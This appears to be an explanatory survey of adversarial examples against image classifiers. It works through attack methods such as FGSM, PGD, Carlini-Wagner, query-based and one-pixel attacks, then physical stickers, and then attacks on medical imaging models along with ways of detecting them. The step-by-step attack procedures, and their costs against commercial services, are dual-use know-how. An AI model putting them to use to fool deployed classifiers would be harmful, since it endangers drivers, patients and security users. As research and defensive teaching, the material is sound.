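# Adversarial perturbations of images and text: how small input changes flip a model's prediction, and which defences hold

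## What is an adversarial perturbation?

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to the input of a machine-learning model, chosen so that the model gives a wrong output while a person sees or reads the same thing as before. The altered input is called an adversarial example. For instance, an image-recognition model may label a photograph of a dog as an ostrich after a faint layer of speckle is added, though a person still plainly sees a dog. The term "adversarial example" comes from *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013), which used images. Researchers have since made adversarial examples for text, speech, video and computer files, according to the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's catalogue of attacks on machine learning (NIST, 2025).

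### Classifiers, losses and gradients

Most of this research concerns classifiers. A classifier takes an input x and returns one label from a fixed list. For an image, x is a long row of numbers: one brightness value per pixel, or three per pixel (red, green, blue) if the image is in colour. A neural network computes from these numbers a score z(c) for every class c, and a formula named softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1:

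p(c) = exp(z(c)) / Σₖ exp(z(k))

The predicted class, C(x), is the class with the highest probability. If the scores are 2 for "cat", 1 for "dog" and 0 for "ostrich", softmax gives probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, so the prediction is "cat".

Training requires a single number for how wrong a prediction is. That number is the loss, and the usual choice for classifiers is the cross-entropy loss, where y stands for the correct label:

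L(x, y) = −log p(y)

In the example, the loss is 0.41 if the picture shows a cat and 1.41 if it shows a dog. The loss rises as the network gives less probability to the correct label.

The gradient of the loss with respect to the input is a list with one entry per input value:

∇ₓL = (∂L/∂x₁, …, ∂L/∂xₙ)

Each entry of the gradient with respect to the input gives how fast the loss rises when that input value increases slightly and the others stay fixed. Training uses the gradient with respect to the network's weights (its adjustable internal numbers) to change the weights so that the loss falls, whereas an attacker keeps the weights fixed and changes the input so that the loss rises. The same software computes both gradients. For a linear classifier, whose score is a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant, g(x) = w·x + b, the gradient of the score with respect to the input is the weight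 vector w. Anyone who can read the weights can therefore tell which input values to change, and in which direction.

### How large is a small change?

Write δ for the perturbation, the difference between the altered input and the original x. In the definition that Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020), in *RobustBench*, use for their public ranking of robust models, δ succeeds if

C(x + δ) ≠ y and ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

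The double bars denote a norm, which measures the size of the change, and ε is the perturbation budget, the largest change the attacker may make. Researchers pick ε small enough that the true label should stay the same. They usually also require that the model classified x correctly before the change.

Most work on images uses one of two norms. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any one pixel value. The ℓ2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. In an image of four pixels, raising only one pixel by 4 brightness levels gives δ = (4, 0, 0, 0), with an ℓ∞ norm of 4 and an ℓ2 norm of √16 = 4. Shifting all four pixels by 2 levels, some up and some down, can give δ = (2, −2, 2, −2), which has the same ℓ2 norm but an ℓ∞ norm of 2. A limit on the ℓ∞ norm therefore allows a small change to every pixel, while a limit on the ℓ2 norm also allows a large change to a few pixels.

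Computers usually store each pixel value as a whole number from 0 to 255, and researchers divide by 255 so that values run from 0 to 1. A budget of ε = 8/255 in the ℓ∞ norm lets every value change by at most 8 levels, about 3% of the full range, so a value of 120 can end up anywhere from 112 to 128. Croce and colleagues use this budget for CIFAR-10, a standard set of 32 × 32 pixel colour photographs in ten classes, and 4/255 for the larger photographs of ImageNet. Their ℓ2 budget for CIFAR-10 is 0.5. The two CIFAR-10 budgets allow very different changes, so a robustness figure means little without its norm and budget. Each CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, and changing all of them by 8/255 produces an ℓ2 norm of about 1.74, more than three times the ℓ2 budget. Conversely, an attacker could use the whole ℓ2 budget to change a single value by 127 levels.

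Text is discrete, so a letter can't be changed by a small fraction the way a pixel's brightness can. Instead of a norm, researchers usually measure changes to text by edit distance, the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one string into another. "Terrible" and "terrlble" are one edit apart. Some researchers count changed words instead. Both counts are a poorer guide to meaning than a pixel norm is to appearance, because a single edit can change the meaning, as when "now" becomes "not". NIST lists discrete inputs and the need to preserve meaning as the main difficulties for attacks on text.

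Before a language model processes text, software cuts it into tokens, units that are often parts of words. A common word may be one token, but with a typo it may split into three or four unrelated ones. A change that a reader overlooks can therefore replace much of the model's input.

A classifier's clean accuracy is the percentage of unaltered test inputs it classifies correctly, and its robust accuracy is the percentage it still classifies correctly under a stated attack and budget. A CIFAR-10 model from March 2021 that once led *RobustBench*, the ranking by Croce and colleagues, had a clean accuracy of 92.2% and a robust accuracy of 66.6% at 8/255, so the attack turned a right answer into a wrong one for roughly a quarter of the test images. According to *VanillaBench* (2026), *RobustBench* is still the most widely used benchmark of its kind. *VanillaBench* also finds that the clean accuracy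 of robust models has improved but remains well below that of ordinary models on harder datasets.

Robust accuracy is the share of inputs for which no perturbation within the budget succeeds. Computing it exactly is intractable for networks of useful size, so researchers run an attack and measure the share of inputs on which it fails. This gives only an upper bound, because a better attack may find perturbations that the first one missed.

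### What the attacker wants, knows and may do

Whether a model is robust depends on what the attacker is assumed to want, know and be able to do. A threat model is an explicit statement of these assumptions. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) divide it into the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. They argue that without a threat model, the claims made for a defence are either impossible to refute or trivially false.

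An attacker may want to cause any error or a particular one. An untargeted attack on a picture of a cat succeeds if the model returns any label other than "cat", while a targeted attack succeeds only if the model returns the label the attacker picked, such as "dog". In some applications, only one kind of error is useful to the attacker. For example, a malware author wants a scanner to classify a malicious program as harmless, and gains nothing if the scanner flags a harmless program as malicious.

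Attackers differ in how much they know about the model. A white-box attacker has full access to it, including its weights, and can compute gradients. A black-box attacker sees only the model's outputs (probabilities, or just the final label) or not even those. Many attackers fall in between, for instance knowing the type of network but not its weights. Biggio and Roli (2017) point out in *Wild Patterns* that even a black-box attacker always knows something. Someone attacking an image classifier, for example, knows that its inputs are pixels and can guess what sort of pictures it was trained on.

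The case for assuming that attackers have white-box access, though this may seem unrealistic, comes from cryptography, where Kerckhoffs' principle holds that a system should stay secure even if the enemy knows how it works. Carlini and colleagues add that a model that withstands white-box attackers also withstands black-box ones, but the converse does not hold.

Researchers disagree most about what the attacker can do, because "a person sees the same thing" can mean several things. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) lay out a range of rules in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*. Under the strictest rule, the attacker receives an input and may make only changes that no human could detect. A looser rule requires only that the content survive. For example, someone who illegally streams a pay-per-view boxing match can crop the picture or film a television screen,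 since the viewers only want to watch the fight. Still looser rules allow the attacker to submit any input that does not look suspicious, or any input that keeps its function, as malware must. Some attackers face no constraints.

Gilmer and colleagues complain that papers on defences mostly study small, norm-limited changes without naming a real attacker who would have to obey such a limit. Evidence from real attacks gives the complaint some support. NIST describes a study of a commercial detector of phishing web pages, in which researchers examined 4,600 samples that the detector had marked as uncertain and found 100 adversarial examples. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images, none of which required optimisation. Carlini and colleagues concede that norm limits match real threats badly, but they defend using them because a model that fails against tiny changes will almost certainly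 fail against a less restricted attacker too. That seems right, and it makes the norm-limited test a minimum requirement, but a good score is weak evidence that a phishing detector can handle changes such as cropped logos.

All these attacks alter the inputs to a trained model, unlike data poisoning, in which the attacker tampers with the training data.

### From spam filters to ostriches

Adversarial perturbations were in use before they had that name. In 2004 Dalvi and colleagues, and then Lowd and Meek, studied how spammers could get past linear spam filters with a few well-chosen changes that left the message readable. Spammers misspelled words typical of spam and added words typical of legitimate mail. Around 2005 they began to put the message inside an attached picture, and when filters began extracting text from pictures, they added random noise to the pictures. Many later papers nonetheless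 date the field from 2014, when attacks on deep networks drew wide attention. Biggio and Roli call this a misconception, and Tekeste, Al-Hussaeni and colleagues corrected it again in *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2026), a survey of twenty years of work.

Earlier evasion methods dealt mostly with linear classifiers. In *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (2013; posted online in 2017), Biggio, Corona and colleagues showed that following the gradient also works against non-linear classifiers, including neural networks. They demonstrated the method on MNIST, a collection of 28 × 28 greyscale images of handwritten digits. Small steps along the gradient turned a "3" into an image that a linear classifier labelled "7", although it only weakly resembled a 7.

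Their main test used malware hidden in PDF files. The classifiers counted how often certain keywords occurred in a file's structure. Deleting keywords could corrupt the file, so the simulated attacker could only add them. Adding 5 to 10 keywords was nearly always enough to get malware past a linear classifier. Hiding the classifier hardly helped, because an attacker who trained a substitute on 100 samples, labelled with the real classifier's predictions, succeeded almost as often.

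The neural networks in this test at first seemed much harder to fool. Their output was nearly flat around most malicious files, so the gradient was close to zero and the search stalled. When Biggio and colleagues added a term that pulled the search towards known harmless files, the attack evaded the networks too. Near-zero gradients later misled many designers of defences in the same way.

Szegedy and colleagues independently found the same kind of attack on much larger image networks. They searched for the smallest perturbation, in the ℓ2 norm, that makes a network return a chosen wrong label while all pixel values stay between 0 and 1. In one test, they took varied, randomly chosen photographs that AlexNet, then a leading image classifier, had classified correctly, and added perturbations that are hard to see. AlexNet labelled every altered picture in their illustration "ostrich, Struthio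 camelus". The root-mean-square change per pixel value averaged 0.0065 over 64 examples, or less than 2 of the 255 brightness levels. They report producing such an example for every sample they tried, on every network they studied, and that a fair share of the altered images also misled networks other than the one they had attacked.

Adversarial perturbations can cause more errors than much stronger random noise. On MNIST, Szegedy and colleagues found that adversarial perturbations with a standard deviation of about 0.06 (on a scale from 0 to 1) reduced a linear classifier's accuracy to 0%. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1, about sixteen times as strong, made the digits hardly readable for people, but 51% were still classified correctly. Szegedy and colleagues do not state which classifier the 51% refers to, so this is only a rough comparison.

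A tighter comparison in the same paper holds the size of the change constant. It covers three small neural networks, each with an error rate of about 2% on unaltered test digits:

| Change to the test digits | Error rate of the three networks |
|---|---|
| None | 2.0–2.1% |
| Gaussian noise, standard deviation 0.06 | 2.2–2.6% |
| Adversarial perturbation made for the network, standard deviation about 0.06 | 100% |

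A perturbation of that size in the right direction makes every prediction wrong, while random noise of the same size has almost no effect. Random testing is therefore poor at finding the weakness. Carlini and colleagues calculate that if a system fails on one random input in a billion, a million random tests have only about a 0.1% chance of exposing the failure.

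## How does an attacker find a perturbation that fools an image classifier?

An attacker who can read a model's weights looks for the direction in which a small change to the image most increases the model's error. For a linear classifier, this takes a short calculation using the weights. Many attacks on neural networks do the same calculation with the gradient in place of the weights. Attackers who can't read the weights can't compute the gradient directly, so they use queries to the model or a second model instead.

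### Many small changes in the right direction

Take a linear classifier for images the size of CIFAR-10's, which answers "cat" when its score g(x) = w·x + b is positive and "not a cat" when the score is negative. It has 3,072 inputs, and suppose that every weight is either +0.01 or −0.01. A perturbation δ changes the score by w·δ, a sum of 3,072 products. With a budget of ε = 8/255, the attacker lowers every input that has a positive weight by 8/255 and raises every input that has a negative weight by the same amount. All the products are then negative, and the score moves by

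w·δ = −3,072 × 0.01 × 8/255 ≈ −0.96

If the direction of each change is instead chosen by coin flip, most of the products cancel. Their sum has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of √3,072 × 0.01 × 8/255 ≈ 0.017.

An image with a score of +0.5 therefore drops to −0.46 under the aligned change, and the answer flips from "cat" to "not a cat". Under random changes of the same size, the score usually stays between 0.48 and 0.52, and zero is almost 29 standard deviations away. An aligned change of 5 brightness levels per value, instead of the allowed 8, is enough to flip the answer.

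*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) gives the general rule. With n inputs and weights of average magnitude m, changing each input by ε in the direction of its weight's sign moves the score by εmn. Quadrupling the number of inputs quadruples this shift but only doubles the typical shift from a change with random signs, while the ℓ∞ norm of the change stays at ε.

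A neural network isn't linear, but close to any given image its loss is approximately so:

L(x + δ, y) ≈ L(x, y) + ∇ₓL · δ

The first term is fixed, so the attacker maximises the second, again a sum of products. No entry of δ may exceed ε in size, and each product is largest when δᵢ uses all of ε and has the same sign as the gradient entry. The best perturbation under this approximation is

δ = ε · sign(∇ₓL)

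The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) computes the gradient of the loss once and adds its signs, scaled by a small step size, to the image's pixels. To reach a chosen label, the attacker uses the loss for that label and subtracts the signs instead.

Goodfellow and colleagues tested FGSM on MNIST digits with ε = 0.25. A softmax classifier without hidden layers misclassified 99.9% of the altered digits. A maxout network, whose units each pass on the largest of several weighted sums, misclassified 89.4%, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its wrong answers. A change of 0.25 is about 64 brightness levels, which anyone can see. They justify a change this large by arguing that each MNIST pixel is in effect either ink or no ink, and that people can still read the altered digits easily.

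The best-known example in "Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" used a far smaller perturbation. GoogLeNet, an ImageNet classifier, correctly labelled a photograph of a panda. After FGSM changed each pixel value by about one brightness level, GoogLeNet labelled the photograph "gibbon", although it looked the same as the original.

### Many steps: projected gradient descent

FGSM trusts the gradient at the original image for the whole distance. Where the loss curves, that gradient may point the wrong way a few brightness levels further on. Kurakin and colleagues therefore split the move into small steps and recomputed the gradient after each. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, added random starting points and made the result, projected gradient descent (PGD), the usual attack for testing and training. It works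 as follows:

1. Start from a random point within the budget around the original image x.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current point, and move every pixel value by a step α in the direction of its sign.
3. Project the result back into the budget: set any value outside xᵢ ± ε to the nearer end of that range, and keep all values between 0 and 1.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 a set number of times. Then, if time allows, restart from another random point. The attack succeeds if any run produces a wrong label.

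In symbols, with Π for the projection, steps 2 and 3 are

xᵗ⁺¹ = Π(xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓL(xᵗ, y)))

Suppose a pixel has the value 120 on the scale from 0 to 255, the budget is 8 levels and the step is 2. A run that starts at 125 and keeps moving up goes to 127 and then to 129, which the projection cuts back to 128.

For CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues used this budget and step size, with 7 steps during training and 20 in their hardest test. For MNIST they used 40 steps of 0.01 within a budget of 0.3.

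More steps and more restarts make the attack stronger, and the effect is clearest on a model that resists weak attacks. An MNIST network that Mądry and colleagues trained on adversarial examples had an accuracy of 95.6% under FGSM, 93.2% under one PGD run of 40 steps, and 89.3% under 20 runs of 100 steps each.

PGD climbs a bumpy loss surface, so it could stop at a poor peak. To test this, Mądry and colleagues restarted it 100,000 times around each of several images. The runs ended at many different points but reached similar losses, with no outliers. They conjectured that no attack relying only on gradients of the loss would do much better than PGD, though they conceded that isolated higher peaks might exist. The conjecture does not cover attacks that use other information, and random search later beat PGD on their own MNIST network.

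### The smallest change: the Carlini-Wagner attack

PGD fixes the budget and looks for an error. The attack in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* by Carlini and Wagner (2016) instead refines the search of Szegedy and colleagues for the smallest perturbation that produces a chosen wrong label t. It minimises

‖δ‖₂² + c · f(x + δ)

The first term is the squared ℓ2 norm of the perturbation. The second is positive as long as the model prefers some other class to t:

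f(x′) = max( max over i ≠ t of z(i) − z(t), −κ )

With κ = 0, f is the highest score among the other classes minus the target's score, or zero once the target is ahead. If the attacker wants "ostrich" and the scores are 2 for "cat", 1 for "dog" and 0 for "ostrich", then f = 2. A larger κ makes the search continue until the target leads by κ.

The constant c sets the balance between the two terms. If c is too small, the search barely changes the image and the label stays correct. If c is too large, the search puts too much weight on reaching the target label, and the perturbation ends up bigger than necessary. Carlini and Wagner therefore repeat the optimisation with different values of c, using binary search to find the smallest one that succeeds.

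Pixel values must stay between 0 and 1, and clipping them to that range can leave the search stuck where the gradient is zero. The attack avoids this by writing each altered pixel value as ½(tanh(v) + 1). Since tanh lies between −1 and 1, any v gives a valid pixel value, and gradient descent on v needs no clipping. At the end, the attack rounds the values to whole brightness levels. The perturbations are so small that rounding can undo their effect, in which case the attack restores it by changing one pixel value at a time.

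Carlini and Wagner use the scores in f because no single value of c would suit the whole search if f used probabilities. The target's probability is almost flat near a confidently classified image and rises steeply further away. They compared seven versions of f on MNIST, and the best version produced perturbations about a third the size of those from the worst, which was the cross-entropy loss that earlier attacks had used.

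They also built a version for the ℓ∞ norm. It penalises every change above a threshold and gradually lowers that threshold. The table gives its results on 1,000 ImageNet photographs against Google's Inception v3 network. Each attack had to make the network output a chosen label, and the perturbation sizes are averages over the attack's successes.

| Attack | Random target label | Hardest of 100 sampled labels |
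|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 2% success, largest change 0.064 | 0% success |
| FGSM in small steps | 99% success, largest change 0.01 | 98% success, largest change 0.03 |
| Carlini-Wagner, ℓ∞ version | 100% success, largest change 0.006 | 100% success, largest change 0.01 |

A change of 0.006 is about one and a half brightness levels. FGSM easily causes errors on a network but almost never makes that same network output a chosen label among a thousand, so a model's resistance to FGSM is weak evidence that it resists targeted attacks.

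FGSM is fast enough to run on every training image. PGD is used to estimate how many test images a model still classifies correctly when perturbations are limited to a given size, and the Carlini-Wagner attack to estimate how much each image must change to get a chosen wrong label. Carlini and Wagner report that their ℓ2 attack is 10 to 100 times slower than most earlier attacks, but never takes more than a few minutes per image.

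### Transfer: attacking a different model

An attacker who lacks the target's weights can attack a substitute model, as in the PDF malware test, and submit the results to the target. This works to the extent that adversarial examples transfer from one model to another. Szegedy and colleagues measured transfer among six MNIST classifiers: three linear ones, two small neural networks and one built on an autoencoder (a network trained to reproduce its input). They perturbed the digits until the source model got every one wrong, then tested the other five models on the perturbed digits.

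The error rates on those other models ranged from 2% to 87.1%. The highest came from two linear classifiers that differed only in how strongly training penalised large weights. One of the lowest came from testing a neural network with two hidden layers on examples made for a linear classifier.

Whether a perturbation made for one network fools another depends as much on its size as on how similar the networks are. Szegedy and colleagues trained two networks on one half of the MNIST training images and a third on the other half. Perturbations that always fooled the network they were made for caused error rates of only 5% to 26% on the others. When the researchers enlarged the perturbations from a standard deviation of about 0.06 to 0.1, those rates rose to between 22% and 98%, while Gaussian noise still caused fewer than 3% errors. Even on networks trained on the other half of the images,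 the enlarged perturbations caused error rates of 22% to 50%.

An attacker who relies on transfer should therefore push inputs well past the source model's decision boundary. The Carlini-Wagner attack includes a margin κ for this purpose, and Carlini and Wagner used it to transfer adversarial examples from an ordinary network to a defended one. Attacking several substitute models at once also makes transfer more likely.

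Transfer attacks require training data similar to the target model's, and they produce a specific wrong label much less reliably than they produce just any wrong label.

### Queries: estimating the gradient from outputs

If the target returns probabilities, the attacker can measure the gradient. The simplest way is to nudge each input value up and down in turn and see how the probability of the wanted label changes. An Inception v3 image has 299 × 299 × 3 = 268,203 values, so measuring one gradient this way would take more than half a million queries.

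Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, nudge all the values at once in random directions. They draw n random noise images uᵢ, query the model at x + σuᵢ and x − σuᵢ, and weight each direction by the difference:

ĝ = (1 / 2nσ) · Σᵢ [p(x + σuᵢ) − p(x − σuᵢ)] · uᵢ

To build the estimate, the attacker adds the directions that raise the probability of the wanted label and subtracts those that lower it. The estimate is noisy, but PGD needs only the signs of its components and still works when many are wrong, as in the linear example.

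Many commercial services don't return the full list of probabilities. In 2018, Google Cloud Vision returned scores for only a few top labels. Ilyas and colleagues handle this by starting from a picture of the target class, so that the target label is already on the list. They then gradually blend in the original image while keeping that label there. If the service returns labels without scores, they add random noise to the current image many times and count how often the target label stays on the list. They use this count in place of the missing score, but getting it takes a very large number of queries.

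### Searching without any gradient

*Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (Brendel, Rauber and Bethge, 2017) introduces the Boundary Attack, which uses only the model's final label and estimates no gradient. It starts from an image the model gets wrong, such as pure noise, or from a picture of the target class. Each round, it makes a random sideways move that keeps the distance to the original image constant, and a small move towards the original. It keeps the new image if the label is still wrong and discards it otherwise. The attack adjusts its step size so that about half the sideways moves succeed, a sign that the boundary between the labels is nearly flat at that scale.

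Brendel and colleagues tested their method on 250 ImageNet photographs and three networks. Its median perturbation was smaller than that of the Carlini-Wagner attack and larger than that of DeepFool, both white-box attacks. They also used the method against two commercial classifiers from Clarifai, one for brands and one for celebrities. An attacker can therefore still find very small perturbations when the scores are hidden, although the search takes longer.

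Later work shortened that search. *HopSkipJumpAttack* (Chen, Jordan and Wainwright, 2019) first uses binary search to find a point on the boundary. It then makes small random moves around that point, records which ones change the label, and uses this to estimate which direction to go next. *ADBA* (2024) avoids most of the binary search. It compares two directions by trying both at the same distance from the original image. If only one fools the model, that direction is better, so the attack doesn't need to locate the boundary exactly.

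Random search is even simpler, and it needs few queries when the attacker can see the model's scores. The Square Attack of Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2019) starts by covering the image with vertical stripes one pixel wide, each raising or lowering a colour channel by the full budget ε. It then picks a square at a random position, sets the change inside it to +ε or −ε for each colour, and queries the model. It keeps the change if the correct label's lead over the others has shrunk. The squares get smaller as the search goes on.

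Square perturbations work well against image networks because these networks process images with small square filters, and a square patch completely fills the filter at more positions than any other shape of the same area. Andriushchenko and colleagues needed an average of 73 queries to fool ResNet-50, a common ImageNet classifier, with squares, and 339 when they changed the same number of scattered pixels.

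All the figures in the next table are for Inception v3 with ε = 0.05, about 13 brightness levels.

| What the attacker sees | Attack | Goal | Median queries | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scores for all classes | Square Attack | Any wrong label | 24 | 99.7% |
| Probabilities for all classes | Ilyas and colleagues | A chosen label | 11,550 | 99.2% |
| Top label and its score | Ilyas and colleagues | A chosen label | 49,624 | 93.6% |
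| Top label only | Ilyas and colleagues | A chosen label | 2.7 million | 90% |

The first row isn't directly comparable with the others, because its goal, any wrong label, is much easier to reach. On VGG-16, another ImageNet network, the Square Attack needed a median of one query, so the initial stripes alone fooled the network on at least half the photographs.

In 2018, Clarifai charged about $2.40 per thousand queries after the first 2,500, so 11,550 queries would have cost about $22 and 2.7 million about $6,500. Ilyas and colleagues also made Google Cloud Vision return a label they chose, changing each pixel by at most about 25 brightness levels. *Making targeted black-box evasion attacks effective and efficient* (2019) estimates that one such image took 20,000 queries.

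Random search can also expose weaknesses that gradient-based attacks miss. Mądry and colleagues trained an MNIST network against ℓ∞ perturbations only, yet it seemed to resist ℓ2 perturbations too. At an ℓ2 budget of 2.5, PGD with 100 restarts left its accuracy at 36.0%, whereas one run of the Square Attack reduced it to 2.4%. The apparent ℓ2 robustness was mostly an artefact, because the network's gradients had steered PGD in unhelpful directions. The standard test AutoAttack includes the Square Attack to catch such cases.

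### One perturbation for most images

The attacks so far compute a new perturbation for each image. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, found single perturbations that fool a network on most natural images. Their algorithm goes through a set of training photographs. Whenever the current perturbation fails on one, it adds the smallest change that pushes that photograph over the boundary, then shrinks the total back into the budget. *A Tutorial on Adversarial Learning Attacks and Countermeasures* (2022) reports that such perturbations changed the label of up to 93% of images, and that one made for VGG-16 fooled each of five other networks at least 56% of the time. *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021) reports that about 2,000 training images are enough to fool the network on roughly 50% of ImageNet images.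 Universal perturbations are small and nearly invisible, and they suit an attacker who has no time for optimisation, since adding a stored pattern to a picture takes almost no computation.

### A few pixels

Sparse attacks limit how many pixels change. *One Pixel Attack for Fooling Deep Neural Networks* (Su, Vargas and Sakurai, 2017) studies the extreme case, in which the attacker may change only one. The attack uses differential evolution, which combines candidate changes, each a position and a colour, into new ones and keeps those that give the wrong label a higher probability. This requires the model's probabilities but no gradients. Changing one pixel produced at least one wrong label for 68.36% of the test images in a version of CIFAR-10 from the competition site Kaggle, and for 16.04% of ImageNet test images. The change is small only in the number of pixels. Turning a black pixel white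 is a change with an ℓ∞ norm of 1, the maximum, and an ℓ2 norm of 1.73, more than three times the usual CIFAR-10 budget. A person can often spot the changed pixel in a 32 × 32 picture, but can still recognise the object.

An attacker who wants a particular label has to change more pixels in larger images. Carlini and Wagner start with every pixel free to change and repeatedly freeze those that contribute least to the attack. On Inception v3, they had to change an average of 48 pixels out of about 89,000 to get any wrong label, and 410 to get a randomly chosen one.

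*How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?* (Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat, 2026) suggests that sparse attacks can be much less conspicuous than they usually are. The paper covers white-box attacks that limit the ℓ1 norm, the sum of the sizes of all changes. Its ImageNet limit of 20 would allow an attacker to turn 20 values from black to white or to shift 5,100 values by one level. ℓ1 attacks tend to make a few large changes. Shirian and colleagues also capped the change to any single value and searched for perturbations within both limits.

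In 18 combinations of attack, network and dataset, caps of 32/255 or less preserved a median of 97% of the original success, while the largest change in a perturbation fell by a median of 80%. On ResNet-50, for example, a cap of 4 brightness levels reduced one attack's success only from 89% to 85%. Applying the cap during the search matters, because trimming finished perturbations afterwards lowered success by up to 88 percentage points more. For ordinary networks, then, the glaring dots seem to be mostly a by-product of how these attacks search. Shirian and colleagues found a less uniform pattern for networks trained to resist attacks.

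### Stickers, patches and projected patterns

An attacker who alters a physical object can't control individual pixels, because distance, angle and light change what the camera records. The perturbation has to work across these conditions, so it must be large. *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (2017) describes black and white stickers on a real stop sign, optimised to produce a chosen wrong label. The stickers produced that label in 100% of images taken in the laboratory and in 84.8% of video frames from a moving vehicle. A printed patch can use any colours within its outline, and the attacker optimises them over many scenes and positions. Stickers and patches are both large enough for anyone to see, so the attack relies on people taking them for graffiti or decoration.

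The stop-sign results also applied to a classifier, which only has to name a sign. A car's vision system must first find the sign in the scene, and Lu and colleagues reported in *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017) that the object detectors of the time still recognised the altered signs. *Adversarial camera stickers* (2019) describes a less conspicuous attack, which puts a sticker of faint dots on the camera instead of on the object.

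Researchers at the University of Florida (2026), in *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds*, attacked distance estimation rather than object recognition. When they projected a checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of a vehicle, a system that estimates depth from two cameras judged part of the vehicle to be closer than it was, by enough to trigger braking. The pattern is plainly visible, and ordinary repeated shapes such as fence slats can cause the same error without an attacker.

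## How does added noise change the output of medical imaging models?

Noise too faint for a person to notice can reverse a medical imaging model's diagnosis on nearly every image. Finlayson, Kohane and colleagues (2018) demonstrated this in *Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems*, using yes-or-no classifiers for three of the best-known uses of neural networks in medicine. One detected diabetic retinopathy, a disease of the retina, in photographs of the back of the eye. Another detected pneumothorax (a collapsed lung) in chest X-rays, and the third detected melanoma, a skin cancer, in magnified photographs of the skin. All three were ResNet-50 networks pretrained on ImageNet photographs and then trained on public medical images.

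The main attack was PGD with 20 steps and a budget of 0.02, so each pixel could change by at most about 5 brightness levels. Finlayson and colleagues ran it both with full access to each network and by transfer from a separately trained network of the same type. They also tried adversarial patches, each optimised over the whole training set so that it works on any image.

| Test images | Accuracy, eye | Accuracy, chest | Accuracy, skin |
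|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 91.0% | 94.9% | 87.6% |
| PGD, white-box | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| PGD, by transfer | 0.01% | 15.1% | 37.9% |
| Patch made from a real image | 78.5% | 92.1% | 67.5% |
| Adversarial patch, white-box | 0.3% | 0% | 0% |
| Adversarial patch, by transfer | 3.9% | 9.7% | 1.4% |

PGD reduced accuracy to 0%, compared with the 50% expected from guessing, by turning every correct answer into a wrong one. The networks gave these wrong answers with an average confidence of 100%. Patches made from real images were far less effective than adversarial patches, even though each came from the image that the network had most confidently assigned to the target class. The adversarial patches' effect therefore came from more than covering part of the image.

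Faint perturbations can also be universal, meaning that one stored pattern works on many images. *Universal adversarial attacks on deep neural networks for medical image classification* reports that such patterns fool medical classifiers, causing either any wrong prediction or a specific one the attacker chose.

### Are medical images easier to attack?

In *Understanding Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Based Medical Image Analysis Systems*, Ma, Niu and colleagues (2019) used the same three tasks and type of network to test how small the budget could be for an attack to still work. With a budget of one brightness level, PGD reduced accuracy to 0% on the eye and chest images and 0.4% on the skin images. FGSM, which takes a single step, reduced it to 1.2% on the eye images, 1.9% on the chest images and 30% on the skin images. On chest X-rays, PGD still reduced accuracy to 0.6% with a budget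 of 0.3 levels. Rounding to 8 bits per pixel would erase a change that small, but an X-ray file with 12 bits per pixel could store it.

The attack was easier when the chest classifier had more diagnoses to choose from. With a budget of 0.3 levels, FGSM reduced the classifier's accuracy to 16.3% with two possible diagnoses, 10.1% with three and 3.0% with four.

Medical classifiers are clearly very easy to fool, but the gap between them and ordinary classifiers is much smaller than Ma and colleagues suggest, and there may be none. They conclude that medical images are much easier to attack than natural ones, which they say often need changes of more than 8 levels. The comparison is unfair because they took the 8-level figure from earlier work on attacks that had to produce a chosen label, while their own attacks only had to cause an error, usually in classifiers with only two labels. Carlini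 and Wagner had already forced chosen labels on ImageNet photographs with an average largest change of about 1.5 levels.

Ma and colleagues offer two reasons for the weakness, one of which is the complex texture of some medical images. Maps show that the pixels that most affect the loss cover a larger area in some medical images than in natural ones, so there are more places where a small change matters. They acknowledge that texture explains only part of the effect, since natural images can have complex textures too.

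They put more emphasis on network size, arguing that networks designed for a thousand kinds of object are too large for a simple medical question. When they changed images step by step in two adversarial directions, the loss rose far more steeply around medical images than around natural ones. However, all their medical classifiers used ResNet-50, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of network size from that of the images.

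### Screening out altered scans

The same study found that altered medical images are easy to detect. One of its detectors measures how close an image lies to ordinary training images inside the network. With h(x) for the values in the network's second-last layer, X for the training images of the predicted class and σ for a chosen width, the kernel density score is

KD(x) = (1/|X|) · Σ exp(−‖h(x) − h(x′)‖² / σ²), summed over all x′ in X

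The score is high if many training images produce similar internal values and close to zero if none do. Ma and colleagues trained a simple classifier to separate altered from unaltered images by this score. They also trained detectors directly on the internal values.

A detector's area under the curve (AUC) is the probability that it rates a random altered image as more suspicious than a random unaltered one. Guessing gives 50%. The kernel density detector scored above 99% against all four attacks on all three kinds of image, and a detector using the raw internal values scored above 98%. On natural images, detectors of this kind often score below 80% against some of the same attacks. A detector trained only on FGSM examples also detected the other attacks perfectly.

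One proposed explanation is that medical images activate only a small part of the network's deeper layers, so a disturbance elsewhere stands out. Heat maps of the image regions behind each prediction support this. In a cat photograph, the perturbation moved the highlighted region from the ear to the face, while in medical images it moved the region from the lesion to areas irrelevant to the diagnosis.

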